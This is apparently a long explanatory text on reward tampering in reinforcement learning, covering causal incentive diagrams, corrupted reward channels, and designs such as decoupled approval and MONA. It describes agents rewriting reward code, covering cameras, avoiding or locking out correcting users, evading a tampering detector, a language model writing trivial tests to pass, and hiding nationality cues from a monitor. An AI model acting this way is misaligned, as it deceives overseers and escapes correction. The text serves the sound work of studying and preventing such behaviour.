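Suppose the recommender can show calm posts, which leave the user calm, or angry posts, which make the user angry. An angry user clicks on 70 percent of angry posts and 30 percent of calm ones, while a calm user clicks on 40 percent of angry posts and 50 percent of calm ones. Showing angry posts therefore gets a click rate of 70 percent and showing calm posts gets 50, so the recommender shows angry posts. If it still showed angry posts but the user had the mood that calm posts would have produced, the click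 rate would fall from 70 percent to 40, so the recommender has an incentive to control the user's mood.

A second user clicks on 70 percent of angry posts and 50 percent of calm ones, whatever their mood. The recommender again shows angry posts and makes the user angry, but changing only the mood would leave the click rate at 70 percent. The recommender therefore has no incentive to control this user's mood, and the anger is a side effect. The same causal diagram fits both users, because an arrow means only that one variable may depend on another. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* explains that a causal diagram doesn't specify the form of the functions behind its arrows, so very different reward functions can fit the same diagram.

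A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists. If no path leads from the decision to X, the decision can't affect X, and if no path leads from X to the utility, X can't affect the utility. In either case the agent gains nothing through X, whatever the numbers are. If a path does lead from the decision through X to the utility, Everitt and colleagues prove only that some set of numbers would create an incentive.

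Paths from X to the reward matter less when they pass through the agent's own later actions. If every path does, the agent's only reason to influence X is to make it more informative. For example, if a taxi's camera picture affects the reward only by helping the taxi steer, the taxi's only reason to wipe the camera is to get a more informative picture.

Researchers have since applied the same test to other questions. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) finds that a formal definition of intention has the same graphical criterion. *MONA* (2025) uses the test to study plans in which an early action prepares for an undeserved reward several steps later. For an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, paths lead from each action to every later state and reward. A MONA agent chooses each action for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, so the paths stop at the current step. The theorem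 in *MONA* states that the ordinary agent "has" these incentives, but the criterion shows only that the diagram permits them. The theorem's conclusion about the MONA agent is stronger, because the absence of a path rules out an incentive.

### Kinds of tampering

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use these diagrams to analyse the reward process itself. They distinguish the *intended* reward function, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the *implemented* one, which is usually a program on a nearby computer. The agent receives the first of these two rewards, and the designer cares about the second:

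Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

R\*ₜ = R(Sₜ; Θ\*)

Sₜ is the state at step t, Θₜ are the parameters of the implemented function at that step, and Θ\* are the intended parameters. The implemented parameters can change because people update them or because the agent interferes.

The designer hopes that the implemented function will match the intended one, at least eventually, as long as certain conditions hold. Typically the agent must leave the code alone and must not interfere with the feedback that trains it. *Reward function tampering* means influencing the implemented function by breaking one of these conditions. In the diagram, the first action A₁ can affect the next reward R₂ along two paths:

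- A₁ → S₂ → R₂, by changing the world
- A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, by changing the reward function

The designer wants the agent to use only the first path. The second lets the agent change the code or its output directly. In some versions of *Super Mario World*, some sequences of ordinary moves make the game run arbitrary code, and a capable agent might use this to set its own score. The agent can also interfere with the feedback that trains or updates the function. Everitt and colleagues call this *feedback tampering* and treat it as a form of reward function tampering. In one of their hypothetical cases, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer writes its own update, which always gives the maximum reward.

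*Input tampering* leaves the reward function unchanged but gives it false information. A self-driving car might find a bug in its positioning receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and then stop driving. Here the path runs from the action to the link between the world and the observation, then to the observation, then to the reward.

Some changes in that link are harmless. If the agent turns its head, the camera shows something else, and the designer presumably expected that. Everitt and colleagues therefore define input tampering as changing the relationship between the observations and the task-relevant features beyond the range the designer intended. The definition has to mention the task because a camera with a photograph in front of it still shows whatever is in front of the lens, even though a clean picture no longer means the floor is clean.

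An agent that shares a camera with its reward function has some reason not to cover it, because it may need the picture to act well. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can cover that one without losing information, so it has a stronger net incentive to tamper. A designer who adds a dedicated camera to make the measurement more reliable should therefore make that camera harder for the agent to reach.

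### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate reward function tampering with an agent in a small grid that contains rocks and diamonds. The agent moves objects by walking into them and is supposed to bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. The intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks.

One version of the grid has one diamond and two rocks. Suppose all three fit in the goal area. With the intended reward, bringing only the diamond there earns 1 at every step from then on. Bringing nothing earns 0, bringing everything earns 1 − 2 = −1, and bringing only the rocks earns −2, so the agent does best by doing the task.

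Now the reward depends on two parameters that the agent can change:

Rₜ = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each parameter is a tile in the grid and switches between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on it. The parameters start out wrong, with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. Another tile represents the user, who sets both parameters correctly whenever the agent passes. The designer's conditions are that the agent doesn't walk around the user and doesn't step on the parameter tiles. Once each plan is complete, it earns the following at every step:

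| Plan | Θ_diamond | Θ_rock | Reward received | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the user, then bring the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoid the user and bring the diamond | −1 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| Avoid the user and bring both rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 | −2 |
| Avoid the user, switch the diamond parameter and bring everything | +1 | +1 | 3 | −1 |
| Visit the user, switch the rock parameter and bring everything | +1 | +1 | 3 | −1 |

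Given enough time, an agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both parameters to +1 and collect everything. It can still gain if only one route is closed. If a wall blocks the parameter tiles, the agent earns more by avoiding the user and collecting rocks than by doing the task. If the agent has to pass the user but can still reach the parameter tiles, it can let the user correct the parameters and then switch one of them.

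Avoiding the user counts as tampering, even though the agent never touches a parameter, because the designer relied on the user to correct the mistake and the agent prevented that. An agent in a standard Markov decision process can't distinguish avoiding the user from taking an ordinary detour. Everitt and colleagues point out that one can't identify tampering in such a process without specifying which part of the environment is the reward function and what the designer assumed about it.

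The grid also shows why a path doesn't prove an incentive. Suppose the plans in the first, third and fourth rows take 10, 20 and 30 steps to complete, and that no reward arrives before then. In an episode of 100 steps, they earn 90, 160 and 210, so switching the parameter is best. In an episode of 25 steps, they earn 15, 10 and 0, so the agent visits the user and brings the diamond, even though the path through the parameters exists in both cases. Everitt and colleagues also note that the agent has nothing to gain by changing the implemented function if that function already gives every state the maximum reward.

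In a third version of the grid, the agent tampers with its input. It sees only four tiles at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it saw when it last observed the goal area. By visiting a special tile, it can add a fake diamond that stays in its view as it moves. It gets the most reward by filling all four tiles with fake diamonds and then looking at the goal area. The paper also proposes objectives that would give the agent no reason to do any of this.

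### When the agent sees only corrupted reward

An agent might try to correct for errors in its reward instead of exploiting them. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study whether it could. Their *corrupt reward Markov decision process* adds a corruption function C to the usual definition. In state s, the agent observes the reward

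R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s))

where Ṙ(s) is the true reward. If C returns the true reward unchanged, the state isn't corrupt. One of their examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, had already separated the reward a chess judge issues from the reward that reaches the agent.

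In one experiment, an agent moved around a small grid with a goal tile whose true reward was 0.9 and a corrupt tile whose observed reward was 1 but whose true reward was 0. The agent used *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. It spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. After a million steps, its observed reward was about 0.92 per step and its true reward was less than 0.01, averaged over 100 runs.

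This agent was not trying to work out the true reward, but without further assumptions trying wouldn't help. For every world there is a twin in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption makes up the difference. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.8 when it bakes cakes in the kitchen. Two of the possible explanations are:

| | True reward in the shower | True reward in the kitchen | What is corrupt |
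|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 0 | 0.8 | The shower |
| Twin | 1 | 0.2 | The kitchen |

The robot observes the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends 100 steps in the shower, it earns 0 in the first world, where it could have earned 80. If it spends them in the kitchen, it earns 20 in the twin, where it could have earned 100. Either choice loses 80 in one of the two worlds. Tossing a coin between the rooms gives an expected loss of 40 in each world, and no policy can guarantee a smaller expected loss in both. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, no agent's worst-case loss can be less than half that of the worst possible agent.

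Random errors are easier to handle. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) studies learning when each reward sample is randomly either genuine or supplied by an adversary. An agent that gets mostly genuine samples can compare readings from many visits to the same state. Comparing them doesn't help the robot in the shower, because every reading there is 1. More generally, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes a reward as only *partially identifiable* when the feedback fits several reward functions equally well.

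Even limiting the corruption to a few states doesn't solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues construct worlds with at most two corrupt states, many good ones and free movement between them. They compare an agent that maximises observed reward with one that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. Both agents settle on one state that looks good, and neither can check whether it is. In the worst case, both lose an average of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. If n is 100, the loss is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

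This limits what a designer can gain by following Russell's recommendation to make an agent uncertain of its objective. Such an agent has no incentive to deceive itself, but it still needs evidence that can show when a reading is false.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can't supply such evidence, because the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. *Decoupled feedback* lets it learn the reward of one state while in another. The robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful, or learn from stories about situations it isn't in. Suppose that feedback can be false in at most one room. If the robot is told in both the kitchen and the hall that the shower's reward is 0, but receives a reward of 1 in the shower, it can trust the majority. With feedback from only the kitchen and the shower, it couldn't tell which was wrong.

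If reports from at most q states are false, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from more than 2q states, or from a single state that the designer has made safe. Everitt and colleagues think that stories and careful human evaluations could realistically meet this condition. They are less confident about learning from a supervisor's actions, because these mostly give information about states near the current one.

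The guarantee assumes errors depend on where the agent is. A person who is wrong about showers will give the same answer in every room, so a majority vote won't reveal the mistake. The model also assumes that the agent knows which state it is in and that the corruption function stays fixed. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if the agent can influence the corruption, for instance by building a delusion box. Asking the person in the kitchen also adds that person to the reward process, so the designer has to check whether the robot could gain by influencing them.

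### What the check misses

The check can't detect gaming when the reward process is intact. The churning vacuum cleaner raises its dirt count by changing the floor, and a designer can't close the path from the action through the floor to the reward without making cleaning pointless. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues consider only inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, not gaming. But they also describe input tampering as a type of gaming, so the distinction between gaming and tampering isn't sharp.

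A more detailed diagram can sometimes help. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) draws one for reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers. The diagram has a separate node for misleading features, such as length, and shows how they can directly affect people's preferences and so distort the learned score. But designers can add a node for length only if they already suspect it is a problem.

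The diagram can also be wrong. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues consider rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual ones, with a separate model making the predictions from the user's preferences. The posts still change the user's opinions, but those opinions no longer affect the reward, so the diagram shows no incentive to manipulate them. But if the model was trained on data from users whose opinions earlier posts had already changed, its predictions may include the effect of manipulation. The real system then has a path missing from the diagram. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing the causal relationships, and that relationships that change over time are hard to represent in diagrams.

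The check can only rule incentives out, so its conclusions depend on which arrows the designer omits. It is safer to start with an arrow from the agent's decision to every part of the reward process and remove one only when there is reason to think the agent can't affect that part. Experiments with random actions can find some of the routes by which the agent affects the reward process, but would probably miss one that requires a long, exact sequence, like the moves in *Super Mario World*. The diagram also won't show a route through something the designer never listed.

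Finally, a diagram does not show how strong an incentive is or whether a particular agent will act on it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive, because it takes the causal graph as given and derives the incentives from it. The paper proposes measuring whether an incentive installed in a running system changes what the system does, and notes that an incentive will have no effect if it never enters the agent's decision problem. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), which builds a new modelling framework on the same line of work, still lists reward tampering among the framework's uses. A designer can trace the paths before building the taxi, but has to run the taxi to find out whether it uses them.

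## Choosing an objective that gives no reason to tamper

A designer can try to keep an agent from reaching its own reward process, for instance by isolating or encrypting the reward code. Everitt and colleagues, in their work on reward tampering, don't expect such defences to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable. They recommend changing what the agent maximises so that it gains nothing by tampering. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, each of which protects a different part of the reward process.

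### Judging the future by the present reward function

Suppose the vacuum cleaner can edit its own reward code to return 10 at every step, whatever the state of the floor. A cleaner that maximises the reward it will receive makes this edit at step 1, for an expected total reward of 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 over 1,000 steps, about five times the 1,998 it could get by cleaning.

The edit pays only because the new code will do the scoring. In *current-reward-function optimisation*, the agent predicts which states each plan would lead to and scores them all with the reward function it has now. If Θₖ stands for the function's parameters at step k and m is the last step, an ordinary agent maximises the first of these sums and the redesigned agent maximises the second:

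R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ)

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ)

Suppose for now that the cleaner's present function receives the true state of the floor. If the cleaner edits its code and then does nothing, both squares stay dirty and the plan scores 0. Cleaning still scores 1,998, so the cleaner cleans.

Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing *Gödel machines* in 2007. These programs can rewrite any part of themselves, including their reward function. Dewey discussed a version of the idea in 2011, as did Orseau and Ring.

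In the grid of rocks and diamonds, an ordinary agent could earn 3 a step by switching the diamond parameter and bringing everything to the goal area. The redesigned agent has no reason to switch the parameter, because it judges plans by the initial function, which wrongly gives +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. Under that function, bringing everything is worth only 2 − 1 = 1 a step, while bringing just the two rocks is worth 2. But the agent still aims for rocks, and the person who could correct it is in the grid, where the agent might interfere with them.

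### Whether the agent accepts correction

If people keep changing the function, an agent of this kind uses a different one at each step. It might carry rocks to the goal area, receive a correction and then carry them away. Everitt and colleagues call this *time inconsistency* and describe two ways for an agent to handle it. A *considering* agent predicts how its function will change and what it will do as a result. It works backwards from the last step, because its best action now depends on what it will do under its later functions. An *ignoring* agent plans as if it will choose all its later actions by its present function, even if somebody is about to change it.

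Suppose the owner has mistakenly given the cleaner the dirt count, so it churns, dumping dirt and sucking it up again. After step 100, the owner will come in and install the clean-floor measure. The cleaner can prevent this by locking the door, which takes two steps and costs it one unit of dirt. By step 100 it will have sucked up 50 units. If the owner gets in, it will suck up the one unit left on the floor and then stop. Both kinds of cleaner judge their plans by the dirt count, but they predict different results:

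| Plan | Considering cleaner predicts | Ignoring cleaner predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Let the owner in | 51 | 500 |
| Lock the door | 499 | 499 |

The considering cleaner locks the door. The ignoring cleaner plans as if it will go on churning, so it lets the owner in. Once the owner changes its function, it plans by the new one and cleans the floor.

An agent that doesn't resist correction is often called *corrigible*. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems will try to preserve their reward functions, so that their future actions serve their present goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that he assumes a considering agent. In the grid, the considering agent avoids the user and collects rocks. The ignoring agent has no reason to walk around the user, so it gets the correction and collects diamonds.

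The drawback is that the ignoring agent doesn't care what happens to its own reward function. It would expect 1,996 if it rewrote its code at step 1 and then cleaned, so only the wasted step deters it. If the code might get damaged during cleaning, it would take no precautions, because it would still predict 1,998. A considering agent would take them, since it would foresee that damaged code might leave it with no reason to clean. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether protecting the function from accidents matters more than letting people change it. The ignoring agent looks like the better choice when the designer is still unsure about the function.

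An agent that ignores future corrections also does not prepare for them. If the old function rewards it for throwing something away, it will do so even just before the owner arrives to correct it.

A designer may choose between a considering agent and an ignoring one without realising it. *SARSA*, a relative of Q-learning, estimates the value of an action using the action the agent actually takes next. Q-learning uses the best available next action, whether or not the agent takes it. Everitt and colleagues infer from two earlier analyses that some variants of SARSA may naturally produce considering agents and that Q-learning may naturally produce ignoring ones.

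For both kinds of agent, the reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or programs can read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The function must also score states of the world and not its own future contents. For a considering agent, changes to the function must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter its function just to learn something from the user's reaction.

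### Valuing the floor instead of the picture

A real cleaner's reward function doesn't receive the true state of the floor. If it counts the clean squares in a camera image, the cleaner can cover the lens with a photograph of a clean room. The cleaner's current reward function will then count two clean squares at every step, so the plan scores 2,000 without any change to the code.

Hibbard proposes that the agent first infer a model of its environment from its observations and actions, and then calculate utility from the state of that model. He took the idea from his own motives. While he was writing, he couldn't see his dogs, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He valued the state of the dogs as he understood it, so he had a reason to avoid anything that would mislead him about them. Watching a film didn't mislead him, because he knew it was make-believe.

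Applied to the cleaner when dirt doesn't return, the objectives rank the plans differently:

| Plan | Reward received | Present function, applied to the picture | Present function, applied to the inferred floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 1,998 | 1,998 | 1,998 |
| Rewrite the code at step 1 and do nothing else | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Cover the camera at step 1 and do nothing else | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

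Covering the camera scores 0 in the last column because the cleaner knows that it hung up the photograph and never touched the dirt. If dirt returns every ten steps, a cleaner scored on the picture does better by cleaning once, covering the camera and stopping than by continuing to clean. A cleaner scored on the inferred floor does far better if it keeps cleaning, provided its model includes the falling dirt.

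The agent usually can't be certain of the state, so it averages over the possibilities. In Hibbard's formula, h is the history of actions and observations, q is the most probable model given that history, and z is a possible history of the model's internal states:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u(h, z)

Suppose the camera has been covered for a while, and the cleaner assigns a probability of 0.9 to both squares being dirty and 0.1 to both being clean. The current step is worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, although the picture shows two clean squares. The cleaner also has a reason to keep the lens clear, since it needs the camera to find new dirt.

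This design requires the designer to specify what the agent should value before the agent has learned the model that will represent it. Hibbard distinguishes three cases. In chess, the designer knows the environment completely and can program both the model and the utility function. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, no utility function of this kind is possible. The designer knows the physical world only partly, but can supply descriptions for the agent to match to structures in its model. To specify a particular person, for example, a designer might give a name and address, a physical description and photographs. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or has to keep searching.

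Matching the wrong structure is probably more dangerous than matching nothing. Suppose the designer gives photographs of clean and dirty floors to the cleaner. Its model might have one variable for the floor and another for the camera's picture, and the photographs fit both as long as nothing covers the lens. If the cleaner attaches its utility to the picture, it will cover the camera after all.

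A reward function that correctly matches an agent's model can also stop matching it when the model is retrained. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a model that represents 90 percent confidence in one state over another as (0.9, 0.1). After retraining, the model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses these numbers would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. A considering agent may therefore resist retraining. An ignoring agent won't, but someone has to update its reward function along with its model.

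The model must also keep track of the floor. If the designer trains it only to predict future pictures, representing the floor helps only if the floor might affect some future picture. It might if the cleaner can remove the photograph from the lens, but not if the photograph is glued on. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about the grid with fake diamonds, where the agent can clear its view again, so a good predictive model still has to represent the real diamonds.

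Hibbard suggests starting the agent with a separate training objective that rewards learning about the environment, then switching to the model-based one once the model predicts well. He supports the design with two worked examples and acknowledges he has no proof for a broad class of agents.

A reward function can also avoid false pictures if it depends on the whole history of the agent's actions. For the cleaner, it could give points only for sucking, moving right, sucking again and then doing nothing. Everitt and colleagues prove that such a function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, but it would be easier to program that policy directly.

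The present-function and inferred-state designs protect different parts of the process, so a designer can combine them. Everitt and colleagues argue that, under their assumptions, an ignoring agent with utility based on its beliefs has no reason for either kind of tampering. But combining the designs doesn't improve a bad measure. If the present function is the dirt count, the cleaner will still churn even when it applies that function to the true state of the world.

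### Treating reward as evidence

Another way to handle a reward function that might be wrong is to design the agent to take that possibility into account. In 2011 Dewey proposed that an agent keep a pool of possible utility functions and weight each one by its probability given what the agent has observed. Everitt and Hutter's *value reinforcement learning* uses the reward signal as evidence about the true utility function. The *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) uses a person's actions as evidence.

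Such an agent starts with a probability for each possible objective Θ\* and a *likelihood*, which is the probability of each piece of feedback if that objective were the true one. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(Θ\* | feedback) ∝ P(Θ\*) × P(feedback | Θ\*, the agent's actions)

When the agent compares plans, it has to account for what it would learn while carrying them out. Everitt and colleagues warn that a programmer might be tempted to calculate a best guess at the objective and have the agent plan with that. This would produce an "ignoring agent", which ignores what it could learn and so has no reason to ask a question first.

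Whether the agent gains by manipulating the evidence depends on the likelihood. The cleaner that thinks its owner equally likely to want the dirt count or the clean-floor measure expects 1,249 points if it asks first and 1,000 if it just tidies up. Suppose the owner answers by pressing one of two buttons on a remote control, and the cleaner could press the clean-floor button itself:

- If it knows that its own button presses are no evidence of what the owner wants, it has learned nothing and still expects only 1,000, so it asks the owner instead.
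- If its likelihood treats every press as the owner's, it expects to become certain that the owner wants a clean floor and to score 1,998. It therefore presses the button. If the owner actually wanted the dirt count, the result is worth 2.

An agent whose likelihood takes proper account of its own actions can't expect to shift its average belief in a direction it likes. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process with this property *uninfluenceable*. Everitt and Hutter instead constrain the agent's actions with a rule that refers to the agent's own beliefs, so the designer doesn't have to list every forbidden form of tampering.

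The likelihood is hard to get right because the agent never observes the true reward. It can't learn from experience how feedback relates to that reward, so the designer has to supply the likelihood. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest deriving it from the assumption that people act approximately rationally, with better actions more probable than worse ones. Everitt and colleagues object that this assumption doesn't describe feedback the agent has tampered with, because when the cleaner presses a button, the press needn't be a rational choice by the owner.

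A mistake in the likelihood can also make the agent incorrigible. If the agent wrongly concludes that a correction carries no information, it will ignore it. Ignoring a correction is harmless, or even useful, if the owner pressed the wrong button, but the agent may be the one that is mistaken. Even with a correct likelihood, the agent has a reason to get more information, which can be dangerous if it decides to interrogate its owner by force.

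Armstrong and others have proposed a variant that doesn't require a specified likelihood. The agent maximises the reward function it would have received if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as waiting beside the owner's chair. Pressing the buttons doesn't change what the owner would have chosen in that case. If the owner's way of making updates is stable, the agent can learn to predict the choice from experience. But it may ignore a real correction that the owner wouldn't have made under the safe policy. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent should also treat changes to the learning process as an ignoring agent would, so that people can switch the learning off if it goes wrong.

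Compared with the simple ignoring agent, agents that learn their objective can prepare for several possible corrections, which may make them more careful about side effects. They also take a lot of computation, and their good behaviour depends on probabilities that nobody can check directly.

### Asking about one action while taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, avoid this reliance on the agent's beliefs by changing the feedback that trains it. Their agent learns from *approval*, a supervisor's score for how good an action is, including its later effects. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, a, and asks the supervisor about the other, k. The training algorithm then uses the answer, d, to adjust only the probability of k:

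θ ← θ + αd∇ log π(k | s)

This is useful because an agent that requests a score for the action it takes will always request the score for tampering while it is tampering. Suppose the cleaner cleans half the time and tampers the other half. The supervisor scores cleaning 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score reaches the cleaner at that step.

| | Cleaning | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
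| Supervisor's true score | 1 | 0 |
| Average feedback if the cleaner asks about the action it takes | 1 | 10 |
| Average feedback if it draws the two actions independently | 6 | 5 |

In the last row, the cleaner tampers half the time whichever action it asks about, so both averages rise by 5. Cleaning remains 1 point ahead, so training makes it more likely. Uesato and colleagues prove that tampering leaves the average update unchanged as long as it adds the same amount to the feedback on every action. The supervisor doesn't have to recognise tampering or give it a lower score.

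The guarantee fails if the false feedback depends on the question. If tampering added 10 only when the cleaner asked about tampering, the averages would be 1 for cleaning and 5 for tampering. A cleaner would corrupt the feedback in this way if it persuaded its owner that covering cameras is a good idea. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption excludes many realistic cases.

They tested the method in *REALab*, a simulated 3D world in which the agent can physically disturb its own feedback. The feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each and can unlock a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

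| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning from a reward the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row could gain nothing from the blocks, so its 6 percent tampering was probably accidental. Decoupled approval reduced tampering to the same level. The approval agents in the table used policy gradients. With Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26 percent to 12 percent.

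The detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on an agent it hadn't been trained on. But when the researchers trained an agent against the detector, the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered without setting off the detector in 46 percent of episodes.

These results are averages of only two training runs, and the approval came from a network that the researchers had trained with access to the true rewards. A human supervisor would be less accurate. Most of the improvement in the table came before decoupling. Approval agents maximise the supervisor's score one step at a time, so they have no reason to seek out the blocks. Uesato and colleagues observed that the agent without decoupling tampered only when it came across a block while doing its task.

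### Training for the next step only

*MONA*, whose title stands for *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, develops this limit on how far ahead the agent optimises into a method of its own. Instead of the total reward to come, a MONA agent learns to maximise

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the future. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see the point of each step.

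Suppose covering the camera takes the vacuum cleaner three steps, beginning with picking up the photograph. Ordinary training can make this first step more likely because of the reward two steps later. Under MONA, the step brings no immediate reward, and an overseer who sees no use for the photograph in cleaning won't approve picking it up, and doesn't have to guess what the cleaner would have done with it.

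The Google DeepMind team that developed MONA tested it against ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same feedback for both. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model often wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. It got high rewards but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model got lower rewards but wrote better programs, and the difference appeared across ten training runs of each method.

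In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always matched the correct answer and the applicant's cash flow matched it 70 percent of the time. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA model reached roughly that level. The ordinarily trained model exceeded it by describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but its average penalty was below 0.002 out of 1 for both models. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary model's score fell sharply and the MONA model's didn't.

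The third setting was a small grid in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. An agent could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from data the team released, that an agent with ordinary training did this in 91.5 percent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. With MONA, it never did so and behaved as intended 99.9 percent of the time. The team also started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned the trick, which shows that MONA can remove tampering as well as prevent it.

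In the grid, the overseer's approval was based on perfect knowledge of the intended behaviour. Heath replaced it with approval learned from examples. The best version did not block the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and attributes the poor result to too little training. The agent had barely learned to push a box, so it had little chance to learn to block the camera, and the pilot doesn't show whether learned approval is safe.

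The overseer also has to base its approval on its own judgement of the plan, without observing the results. In the loan setting, the team tried approving each summary according to how well a frozen copy of the model would decide from it. The tone of the summaries again came to hint at nationality, because the frozen copy responded to the hints. If the overseer ran every plan to the end and approved it according to the final reward, MONA would be the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

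This restriction lowers performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder and later judged brilliant. An overseer who took it for a blunder wouldn't have approved it, so a MONA agent would be unlikely to learn it. A MONA agent can still outperform its overseer. If the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the agent provably does at least as well as the expert.

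MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. If the vacuum cleaner can cover its camera in one step, MONA deters it only if the overseer's disapproval outweighs the immediate reward. The agent also still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action. The designer therefore needs to divide the work into steps small enough for someone to judge. The team advises against using MONA for current systems because it considers monitoring and correction sufficient for them. It presents MONA as preparation for agents whose plans people can't follow.

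### Comparing the designs

| Design | What the agent maximises | Tampering it gives no reason for | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present function, considering later changes | Future states, scored by today's function | Rewriting the function for a higher score | The function is private, scores only states and carries no information about the world | The agent resists correction |
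| Present function, ignoring later changes | The same, as if the function will never change | Rewriting the function or avoiding correction | The function is private and scores only states | The agent doesn't protect the function from accidents |
| Inferred state | Utility of the world as the agent's model represents it | Falsifying the sensors | The model tracks what matters, and the function reads the right part of it | The designer has to specify the state before the agent learns its model |
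| Reward as evidence | Expected score on an unknown objective | Steering the feedback towards an easier objective | The likelihood allows for the agent's own influence | Heavy computation; the agent may dismiss corrections or seek information by harmful means |
| Decoupled approval | Approval of an action drawn separately from the one taken | Raising all feedback equally | Tampering shifts the feedback on every action by the same amount | A supervisor has to judge long-term effects |
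| MONA | Immediate reward plus approval | Preparing to tamper at a later step | The overseer can judge each step and doesn't rely on its results | The agent misses good plans that the overseer can't understand |

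## Placing tests, graders and human raters around a language-model agent

Whichever of these designs a developer chooses, a language-model agent's score or approval usually comes from tests, another model or a person. Coding agents are a useful example because they can read and change much of what surrounds them.

A typical coding agent receives a bug report and a copy of a project's files. The language model writes commands, and a surrounding program runs them and returns the results as text. The model can read files, edit them and run the project's tests until it submits its changes. A grading program then runs further tests to check whether the bug is fixed. During training, an algorithm also uses the grade to adjust the model.

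Sutton and Barto's rule places almost all of this setup in the environment, because the model has absolute control only over the text it writes. For example, it can start a test run but can't set the result.

### What a coding agent can reach

| Part | Can the agent read it? | Can it write to it? | Can it influence it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds | Usually not | No | Through training | Anything learned earlier comes with the agent, including leaked answers |
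| Context, the text the model works from | Yes | Its own messages | Yes, by choosing which files and results to bring in | Text from a stranger's file can act like an instruction |
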